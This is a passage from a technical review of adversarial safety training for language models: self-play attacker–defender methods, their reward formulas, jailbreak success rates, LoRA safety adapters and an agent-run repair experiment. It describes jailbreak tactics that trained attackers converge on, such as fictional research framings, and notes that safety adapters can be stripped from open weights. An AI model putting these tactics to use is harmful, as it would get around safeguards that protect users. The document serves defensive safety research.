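| None | 27.8% | 86.4% | 39.0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed attacks | 13.2% | 59.4% | 12.4% | 22.9% |
| Self-play | 7.6% | 31.8% | 5.8% | 20.7% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary data | 15.9% | 56.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| Self-play and ordinary data | 16.1% | 48.9% | 22.2% | 34.9% |

Self-play gave much better protection than fixed attacks, but both made the model worse at following instructions. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend mixing in ordinary supervised training on the original model's answers to harmless prompts. This restored the AlpacaEval score but removed most of self-play's advantage, leaving only the gap on WildJailbreak. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, self-play kept its lead on WildJailbreak (37.2% compared with 50.5%) and a small one on HarmBench, but not on DAN. The case for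 training the attacker alongside the defender is therefore fairly weak when the defender also has to stay useful.

The recommended version of Self-RedTeam also resisted some attacks written against the finished defender. On the 7B model, PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, fell only from 88% to 80%. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, which may be why it helped so little against X-Teaming.

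The private reasoning mattered most for over-refusal. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After self-play without the reasoning, it answered 52.8%. With the reasoning, it answered 85.2%, and adding ordinary data raised this to 93.6%.

### Replaying past failures

A co-trained attacker may move on before the defender has properly learned to handle an attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, deal with this by giving a self-play system a memory. Their system, Safety Self-Play, also uses one model for both roles. A judge scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. The score $S$ sets both rewards:

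$$r_{\text{attack}}=\frac{S-1}{4}\qquad\qquad r_{\text{defence}}=\frac{5-S}{4}$$

An answer that scores 2 earns the defender 0.75 and the attacker 0.25. When the defender's reward is low, the system saves the attack prompt. When the attacker's reward is low, it saves the harmful goal in a separate pool. It then chooses what to replay by giving each saved item $i$ a priority:

$$u_i=(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

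Here $\bar r_i$ is the item's latest reward, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ is a constant. The left-hand term raises the priority of hard items, and the right-hand term raises the priority of rarely replayed ones. Suppose the pool holds 100 items and $c=0.5$. An attack with a reward of 0.25 that the system has replayed eight times has a priority of about 1.11. An easier one with a reward of 0.5 that it has never replayed has a priority of about 1.57, so the system replays it first. After each replay, the new reward replaces the old one, and an item leaves the pool when its reward reaches a threshold.

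On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR succeeded on 80.4% of harmful requests before training, 5.5% after self-play without replay, and 2.4% after self-play with replay. DAN's success rate fell from 92.4% to 4.3% without replay and 1.3% with it. Self-play accounted for most of the reduction, but replay removed about half or more of the remaining successes for all six attack methods tested. This is better evidence for replay than the training in rounds provided, although it comes from replaying hard cases within one run, not attacks from a much earlier round.

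However, the reward does not discourage over-refusal, because every training goal is harmful and a refusal earns the defender the top score. The trained model refused 25.3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Wang and colleagues point out that the four other defences in the comparison refused more, but they give no figure for the untrained model, so it isn't clear how much of the refusal came from training. The model's MMLU score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, a larger loss than in most of the studies so far.

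### Two models and a choice between answers

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is unsafe to use as a defender. Their system, AdvGame, trains a separate model for each role.

AdvGame also avoids the zero-sum reward, because it makes the attacker's job too easy. Under that reward, the attacker wins if it makes the defender produce gibberish, since the defender has neither helped the user nor safely redirected them. AdvGame instead gives the attacker the defender's two goals, swapped, and gibberish meets neither of them. On a harmful request, the defender should steer the user towards safe, related information, while the attacker should get it to comply. On a harmless request, the defender should comply,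 while the attacker should get it to steer the user away.

For each original request, training works like this:

1. The attacker writes two versions. A judge checks that each one keeps the meaning of the original.
2. The defender writes two answers to each faithful version.
3. The judge picks the better answer in each pair, by the defender's goal for that kind of request.
4. The judge compares the two winning answers by the attacker's goal. The version that led to the preferred answer wins.
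5. Both models train on their pairs of winners and losers with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The judge compares answers because language models choose between two texts more reliably than they score a single one. AdvGame also generates its training text with an averaged copy of each model's weights, which changes more smoothly than the latest weights.

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

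| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaged copies | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped, but much less than the other two choices. Even when the attacker never improved at jailbreaking, the defender became far more robust than before training, when the three rates were 31.6%, 69.6% and 36.3%. Much of AdvGame's benefit therefore comes from training the defender on its own newly generated answers, with a good comparison between them.

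The protection was strongest against attacks in ordinary prose, the only kind AdvGame's attacker writes. The success rate of PAIR, which writes such attacks, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, which searches for noise-like suffixes, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%.

Llama 3.1 8B gave worse results. The DAN rate fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, and the model answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker, which didn't produce enough difficult harmless prompts to teach the defender when not to refuse.

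They also tried replacing DPO with GRPO, which compares each reward with the average of its group. On Qwen, training fluctuated and the defender was less safe than with DPO. On Llama, DAN prompts succeeded only 0.3% of the time, but the model drifted towards refusal despite training on harmless requests, and it answered just 45.6% of the harmless look-alikes.

### How AdvGRPO scores the two models

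At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, got GRPO to work for co-training with more detailed rewards and a different schedule. Their method, AdvGRPO, trains two separate models through LoRA adapters. GPT-4.1 acts as the judge and gives each answer marks from 0 to 10 for how well it meets the request ($a$), how harmful its content is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). These marks give two rewards:

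$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{a(c+d)}{200}\qquad\qquad \mathcal{H}=\frac{a\,d}{100}$$

On a harmful request, the attacker's reward is $\mathcal{A}$ and the defender's is $1-\mathcal{A}$. A complete harmful answer with marks of 10, 9 and 9 gives the attacker 0.9 and the defender 0.1. A flat refusal has $a=0$, so the defender receives 1. On a harmless request, the defender's reward is $\mathcal{H}$, which is 0 for a flat refusal. Half of each defender batch consists of harmless requests.

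The attacker also gets a reward, $\mathcal{P}$, for the prompt itself, which is high when the prompt stays faithful to the harmful goal, follows the assigned strategy and reads fluently. The attacker can therefore still learn when the defender refuses everything. Two automatic checks block shortcuts. The attacker gets no prompt reward if it seems to be answering the harmful request itself, and the defender gets no reward for replying to an English request largely in another script, because that might confuse the judge.

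### A group of four attacks worked by hand

Suppose the attacker writes four attacks on one request and they earn attack rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.4, so the differences from it are 0.4, 0, −0.2 and −0.2. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.16+0+0.04+0.04}{4}}\approx 0.245$$

Dividing the differences by 0.245 gives advantages of about 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the 0.8 attack more probable and the two 0.2 attacks less probable. The 0.4 attack has no effect because its value equals the average. If a defender's four answers to an attack had the same values of $\mathcal{A}$, its rewards would be 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and its advantages would be the same numbers with the signs reversed.

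AdvGRPO also includes the prompt reward, which counts half as much. It normalises the two rewards separately before adding them, a technique called GDPO. If it normalised only the total, a reward that varies little would have almost no influence. In this example, the prompt rewards are 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Attack | Attack reward | Normalised | Prompt reward | Normalised | Separate normalisation | Adding first |
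|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.63 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.13 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.82 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.32 | −0.95 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.82 | 0.6 | +1 | −0.32 | −0.74 |

The "separate normalisation" column is the normalised attack reward plus half the normalised prompt reward. AdvGRPO then rescales these values across the whole batch. Attacks 3 and 4 were equally unsuccessful, but attack 4 was a better prompt. Adding the rewards first barely separates them, while normalising separately puts them a full point apart. However, a difference of 0.1 in the judge's marks may be noise, which this method would magnify.

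Each of the defender's groups contains only harmful or only harmless requests, so a single reward applies within a group. Normalising rewards by group keeps the safety and helpfulness rewards on comparable scales.

### A head start for the attacker

AdvGRPO updates one model for ten steps while the other stays frozen, and then they change places. A run lasts up to 500 steps.

If both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Almost every attack then fails and the rewards in each group are nearly identical, so both models have little to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone first, against GPT-4.1. This raised the single-prompt success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker on held-out requests from 23.3% to 79.1%. Making the same model willing to attack by removing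 its refusals was not enough, since the resulting attacker succeeded 22.5% of the time.

### The comparison on Qwen2.5-7B

Bullwinkel and colleagues used AdvGRPO to co-train Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, once against a 7B attacker and once against a 14B one. With the 14B attacker, attack success fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN prompts. AdvGame, their comparison method, reached 4.7% on HarmBench and 10.3% on DAN prompts, but complied with only 81.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 93.6% for AdvGRPO.

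That makes AdvGRPO look less robust but more helpful. However, Paulus and colleagues produced the AdvGame and Self-RedTeam figures using GPT-4o as the judge, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used the classifier recommended for each test. The untrained model's scores show how much this difference matters.

| | Untrained (AdvGRPO tests) | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Untrained (AdvGame tests) | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
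|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench success | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak success | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN success | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest success | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% |

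Before any training, the same model complied with 95.6% of the XSTest prompts in one set of tests and 82.4% in the other. AdvGame lowered the rate by 1.2 percentage points and AdvGRPO with the 14B attacker lowered it by 2.0, so the apparent advantage in helpfulness disappears. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compliance fell by 10.4 points with AdvGRPO and the 14B attacker, and by 5.6 with AdvGame. AdvGame also cut attack success by a larger proportion on WildJailbreak (88% compared with 75%) and on DAN prompts (72% compared with 39%). AdvGame looks like the stronger defence on this model, but confirming this would require testing both with the same judge.

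Self-RedTeam's measured effect may also depend on the test. It did not change the success rate of DAN prompts in Paulus and colleagues' tests, whereas Liu and colleagues measured a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%.

Comparing attackers within AdvGRPO is fairer because the tests were the same. The defender trained with the larger attacker was safer on all four sets of attacks but answered fewer harmless prompts. Each result comes from a single training run. General ability hardly changed, with the MMLU score falling from 73.5% to 73.3% after training with the 14B attacker.

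### What happened when parts were removed

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the full method and three reduced versions for 300 steps, using three random seeds for each. The table gives mean success rates and standard deviations.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 1.9 ± 0.6% |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% | 2.1 ± 1.4% |
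| Models change places every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 1.9 ± 0.5% |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 3.1 ± 2.2% |

Removing any of the three parts raised the average attack success rate on HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN. The attacker's head start seems to matter most, which fits the better results with a larger attacker. But three runs are weak evidence for differences of this size. Without the head start, the average on WildJailbreak rose by about 10 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs was 17. Separate normalisation may mainly make results more consistent, since results on HarmBench and WildJailbreak varied much more without it.

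None of the changes made the defender less helpful. Average compliance with harmless XSTest prompts was 95.6% for the full method and slightly higher for the others. GRPO can therefore be stable in co-training, at least for this model and these rewards, although Paulus and colleagues had trouble with it.

### Whether a moving defender keeps attacks varied

In theory, co-training should prevent diversity collapse, because the defender learns to block whichever tactic the attacker overuses. Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they had GPT-4o sort attacks into the 35 tactics that the WildTeaming researchers had defined by hand. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and its effective number of tactics was 1.9. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number was 4.6.

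Wang and colleagues conclude that self-play is enough to produce varied attacks without a reward for variety. Their attacker's diversity scores were above 0.94 against all six target models, about the same as those of Jailbreak-R1, which has such a reward. But the scores are based on self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, so an attacker that repeats one tactic in different words can still score well.

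Bullwinkel and colleagues report the opposite for AdvGRPO, whose attacker narrowed to a few framings. The length of training may explain the difference. In Tava's experiment, a learning defender delayed such narrowing but didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, while AdvGRPO's co-training ran for up to 500. The attackers and training methods also differed, which could also explain the results.

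Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on the attacker's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. One adds a reward for higher entropy when it drops too low. The other, OPEFO, strengthens or weakens individual token updates to keep entropy roughly steady. The researchers trained three 14B attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, then had each write eight attacks per request.

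| | No remedy | Entropy reward | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO barely changed the attacks. With or without it, nearly all the sampled attacks presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The entropy reward produced a few more settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but the attacker still gave each harmful request an innocent fictional or professional purpose. The reward also lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, and a slightly stronger version of it made the attacks incoherent.

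Both remedies work on tokens, but the attacker can choose less predictable words while keeping the same tactic. The defender, GPT-4.1, stayed fixed in this experiment, so the results don't show whether either remedy would work better against a defender that learns during training.

In AdvGRPO, the defender trained with the 14B attacker cut attack success by 75% on HarmBench and 93% on WildGuardTest, but by only 39% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's range may have been too narrow to include anything like the DAN prompts. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and results from the other systems suggest further causes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding ordinary data to self-play raised the attack success rate on DAN from 5.8% to 22.2%, although that data contained no attacks. After AdvGame training, the rate was 10.3% for Qwen and 42.0% for Llama.

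A proper test would be to co-train defenders against attackers that succeed equally often but differ in how many tactics they use. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose creating this variety by rewarding new strategies or by giving the attacker several system prompts. They also suggest adding outside jailbreaks to the defender's training, which could lower the DAN rate even if their explanation is wrong.

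## Training a small adapter instead of the whole model

Most of the methods described so far change the defender's weights, and those that work in rounds do so repeatedly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, whereas low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to reduce the computing resources needed to customise very large models. It has since become common in safety work, and AdvGRPO uses it for co-training.

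### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers $x$ for each token and multiplies it by a matrix $W_0$. LoRA adds a second term to the result $h$:

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those to $d$ numbers. $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the adapter's strength. At the start of training, $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

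A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has

$$(16\times 4{,}096)+(4{,}096\times 16)=131{,}072$$

weights, or 0.78% as many. The product $BA$ is still a full-sized matrix and can change every entry of $W_0$. But the changes have to follow a pattern: the adapter can respond to at most 16 independent directions in the layer's input, and can shift the output in at most 16. Hu and colleagues expected this to be enough because earlier work suggested that adapting a pretrained model requires changes in only a few directions.

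### Layers, rank, scale and learning rate

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on the attention layers. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports much better results with adapters on all layers, and nearly all of the benefit came from the MLP layers. An attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million, so the number of weights doesn't explain the difference.

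The rank determines how much an adapter can learn. Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512. In supervised training, low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. One explanation is that a single reward at the end of an answer carries about one bit of information. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each would supply about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights.

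Dividing $\alpha$ by the rank $r$ keeps the best learning rate roughly the same at different ranks. That rate was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in very short runs. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate may therefore disadvantage one of them. LoRA's performance also suffered more than full fine-tuning's with large batches, and raising the rank did not help.

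### Why adapters suit repeated training

Training an adapter mainly saves memory, because training software stores extra numbers for every weight it updates. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file saved after training shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so developers could keep the adapter from every round.

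LoRA saves less than a third of the computation, by Thinking Machines' count. For a square matrix with $N$ rows, full fine-tuning takes $3N^2$ multiplications per token and LoRA with rank $r$ takes $2N^2+6Nr$. With $N=4{,}096$ and $r=16$, LoRA needs 67% as many. This saving may matter little if the search for attacks takes most of the time, as in Yun and colleagues' Active Attacks.

Adapters also make it easy to undo a bad training round. If a new adapter makes the defender refuse too much, developers can remove it and return to the previous version. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) reports that attaching an adapter to a 7-billion-parameter model took about one second and detaching it took 0.02 seconds.

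Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), need the original model's probabilities as a reference. Keeping a second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for this takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. LoRA makes the second copy unnecessary, because the training program can switch the adapter off, calculate the reference probabilities and switch it on again. If the reference is the previous round's model, as in SEAS, the program has to leave the earlier adapters on and switch off only the newest one.

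An attacker and a defender built on the same model can also share one copy of its weights, with a separate adapter for each. Current serving software can run several adapters in one batch.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on jailbreak data in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They paired 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and used this safety data to train three chat models. One version of each model was fully fine-tuned on the safety data alone, another was fully fine-tuned on the safety data plus 12,000 general examples, and the third had a LoRA adapter trained on the safety data alone. The table gives results for two of the models. The WildJailbreak test attacks came from outside the training collection, and MATH-500 is a set of maths problems.

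| Model and training | WildJailbreak success | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full, with general data | 16.25% | 6.80 | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.30% | 7.43 | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.3% | 32.6% |
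| Full, with general data | 15.30% | 7.10 | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.5% | 45.6% |

Full fine-tuning on safety data stopped almost every attack but sharply lowered Llama's MMLU score. Mou and colleagues inspected the damaged models' answers and found that the models often refused harmless instructions. Adding general data reversed much of the damage but let many attacks succeed again. The adapter gave most of the protection of full fine-tuning and kept nearly all of the model's ability. On the third model, Mistral-7B, it lowered attack success from 56.7% to 7.2% and the MMLU score by about 3.5 points.

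None of the seven tests in this comparison measures refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Mou and colleagues also found that the advantage depended on how they trained the adapter. When they used DPO instead of supervised training, 29.4% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against Qwen with LoRA, compared with 16.0% when they trained the whole model with DPO on the same safety data. LoRA did preserve more of Qwen's maths ability.

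Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They tested the models after every pass through the data, so their results don't depend only on the final model, which may have trained for too long. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them similarly safe while keeping their scores on maths, science and coding close to the original, although a few fell slightly.

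On the 14-billion-parameter model, adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible rank, gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning. Adapting only the up-projection, one of the three matrices in each MLP layer, worked at least as well as adapting all three. The middle layers mattered most. Adapters on 16 of the model's 48 layers did about as well as adapters on all of them in maths and science, and only slightly worse in coding.

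However, Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the models only on plain harmful requests. They left out jailbreaks because, they argue, resisting them typically takes defences beyond safety fine-tuning. Their results therefore show that a rank-1 adapter can teach a reasoning model to refuse plain harmful requests, but not that it can teach the model to refuse jailbreaks. LoRA also failed to strike a good balance on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that follows instructions without extended reasoning.

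### When a low-rank change should leave other skills alone

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their results with a simplified linear model. It has a base task, which stands for the skills to preserve, and a new task, which stands for safety. Let $C$ be the loss of a model that always outputs zero. They prove that full fine-tuning solves the new task but raises the loss on the base task to at least $C$. If the adapter's rank is high enough for the new task, LoRA also solves it, and the loss on the base task is at most about

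$$C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{D_{\text{base}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the adapter's rank minus the rank the new task needs, and $D_{\text{base}}$ measures how many directions the base task uses.

Suppose safety needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 16, so that $\Delta=15$. If the base skill uses 118.5 directions, the loss on it is at most 13% of $C$. If it uses 15.5, the bound rises to 97% of $C$, which guarantees almost nothing. This could explain the poor result on the small instruction-following model, if following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does. A rank that is too low limits how well the adapter can learn the new task. If that task uses four directions, a rank-1 adapter leaves at least 75% of its loss.

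The proof assumes that the two tasks depend on completely separate directions in the input. This fits maths problems and plain harmful requests fairly well, since they have little in common. But jailbreaks and benign look-alikes share much of their wording and structure, so the theory gives no assurance about over-refusal.

Mou and colleagues offer a related explanation based on measurements of real models. They compared the main directions of each weight change with those of the original matrix, using a similarity score that is 0 for perpendicular directions. The highest scores were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA also changed the models' internal activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreaks. These results fit the idea that LoRA's changes mostly avoid interfering with existing skills. But random directions in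 a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so a low score alone doesn't show that training found directions specific to safety.

The two studies reached different conclusions about adapter rank. Mou and colleagues found that very low ranks damaged general ability slightly more and very high ranks weakened the protection. They trained on jailbreaks, which may require more directions than the plain requests in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's data.

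### Whether low rank prevents overfitting

A rough calculation suggests that even the smallest possible adapter could memorise its training attacks, so having few weights would not force it to learn something more general. Thinking Machines cite a finding that neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimate that memorising text takes at most about 1 bit per token. At 2 bits per weight, a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, could hold about 6 million bits for Llama 3.1 8B. That is fifty times the 120,000 bits needed to store the 1,200 refusals in *Rainbow Teaming*'s training set, assuming they average 100 tokens each.

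A low-rank adapter can still change the weights a lot, because the rank limits how many directions the change can use but not its size in each direction. In most layers, Mou and colleagues measured larger weight changes with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

Experiments also give little reason to think that low rank prevents overfitting. Paulus and colleagues used LoRA to train the AdvPrompter defenders, which became vulnerable again after their attacker trained further. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for small classifiers that detect harmful prompts. It reports the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where guessing scores 0.5. On WildJailbreak, which was not the source of the training data, one type of classifier scored 0.56 with LoRA and 0.60 with full fine-tuning, and another scored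 0.71 with LoRA and 0.77 with full fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter model given only instructions scored 0.90. Full fine-tuning generalised slightly better here, but neither method did well. When the classifiers had to make yes-or-no decisions, neither method was consistently better, and results varied widely between runs.

Adapters can also learn quickly from a few bad examples. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) trained vision-language models on data containing some harmful samples, and the LoRA versions became less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones. After the researchers removed the harmful samples and trained again, the two versions performed about equally. A mislabelled attack could do similar damage in a jailbreak dataset, so an adapter doesn't reduce the need for a careful judge.

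Low rank seems to help a model retain its skills. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* also reports that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, and traces most of the remaining forgetting to a few strong new directions in the weight matrices, called intruder dimensions. Shrinking them restored much of what the model had forgotten with little loss on the new task. These directions can accumulate when a model is fine-tuned repeatedly. This is a reason to start each round of training from the original weights with a new adapter, instead of permanently adding each adapter to the weights before training the next.

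### One adapter or several

Developers could train a separate adapter for each attack family, then update one, such as the role-play adapter, without retraining the others. But each adapter would teach the model to refuse, and their effects could add up.

He et al. ran into this problem with Locket, a system that makes a model refuse to use features a customer hasn't paid for, such as maths or database queries. They trained one refusal adapter per feature, using adversarial changes to the model's internal activations to make each refusal hard to bypass. They then tried eight standard methods of merging the adapters for all but one feature. Seven made the model refuse almost everything, including the feature that should still have worked. The eighth kept that feature working, but the model no longer refused to use the others.

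Their solution limits the strength of the combined change in each layer. Let $\|\Delta W\|$ be the most that a change can stretch any input. Locket adds the adapters together and then shrinks the total if necessary, so that

$$\|\Delta W_{\text{merged}}\|\;\le\;\tau\,\max_i\|\Delta W_i\|$$

where $\Delta W_i$ is the change from adapter $i$ and $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1. If three adapters each have strength 1 and push in the same direction, their sum has strength 3. With $\tau=0.8$, Locket scales the sum down to 0.8. Accuracy on maths was then 45% when maths was the unlocked feature, compared with 40% for the original model, and the other features stayed locked. The method began to fail with more adapters. When six or seven features were locked, the model answered up to 12% of the questions in some of the subjects it should have refused.

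*Palette* (2026) limits interference differently, by training each adapter to change almost nothing outside its own subject, so that developers can add the adapters together. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) instead chooses and weights adapters separately for each input. Either method would be harder to apply to attack families than to subjects, because many jailbreaks combine tactics from several families, and an attack from a new family might not activate any adapter.

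A single adapter trained on all known attacks avoids these problems, and the limited evidence favours it. Mou and colleagues split 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added one group in each of three rounds of LoRA training. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, 21.7% and 14.6% over the three rounds. In their main experiment, one adapter trained on the same collection in a single run reduced the rate to 7.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 1.5% after three rounds and 0.5% after the single run. The comparison is rough because the amount of training may have differed. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how well adapters would work against an attacker who changes methods after every round.

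### Merging an adapter or keeping it apart

Once an adapter is trained, developers can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W_0$ and save the result as an ordinary model, which runs as fast as the original. Keeping the adapter separate makes it easier to replace, but anyone who controls the model's files can leave it out. A separate safety adapter therefore offers little protection against a determined user when the model's weights are public.

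Merging adapters or weights for other skills into a model can change how well it resists jailbreaks. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) tested this with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. On two models with strong safety training, adding a maths skill lowered the attack success rate and adding the weights of an uncensored model raised it. On Mistral, which had weaker safety training, both raised it. Four merging methods gave nearly identical results on the first two models, so the choice of weights mattered much more there than the merging method.

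Developers can also run the original and adapted models together. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, describe an earlier method, SafeDecoding, that uses a LoRA-trained copy of the model as a safety expert. For each new token, it combines the two models' probabilities:

$$p=p_{\text{base}}+\beta\,(p_{\text{expert}}-p_{\text{base}})$$

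If the original model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.2, the expert gives it 0.9, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then the combined probability is 0.55. Developers can adjust the strength of the defence without retraining, but they have to run two models. Shen and colleagues reduce the computation by using a smaller model as the expert, and they change the original model's output only when the two models' outputs persistently differ.

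### The blue-teaming experiment

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, November 2026) tested whether an AI agent could run the whole process of repairing a model's safety. The starting model was a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose weights had been edited to remove its refusals. The agent, GPT 6.1 Sol, had 12 hours, a server with one GPU and a set of 338 test questions that it could use without limit. It wrote training conversations, fine-tuned the model on them, studied the failures and tried again.

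Each attempt trained a fresh LoRA adapter on the same damaged model. The agent could apply what it had learned from earlier attempts, but it could not get a good score just by training one adapter for longer. Discarding a failed adapter also removed its side effects. A candidate had to score well on avoiding harm, answering harmless requests and giving whatever help was safe. It was ineligible if its refusal rate on harmless requests was more than five percentage points above the damaged model's.

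The agent selected candidate 53, which had been trained on 1,098 distinct conversations, some repeated to make 3,230 examples. Skye and Eam then tested it on 337 new questions. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, graded each answer three times.

| | Official Gemma | Refusals removed | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that an answer gave harmful help | 26 of 663 | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
| Judgements that the model refused a harmless request | 8 of 348 | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |

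The repaired model gave less harmful help than Google's official version, but its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0% to 7.2%, exceeding the five-point limit. The adapter had met the limit on the questions used during development, so this is a small example of a model selected on one set of questions doing worse on another.

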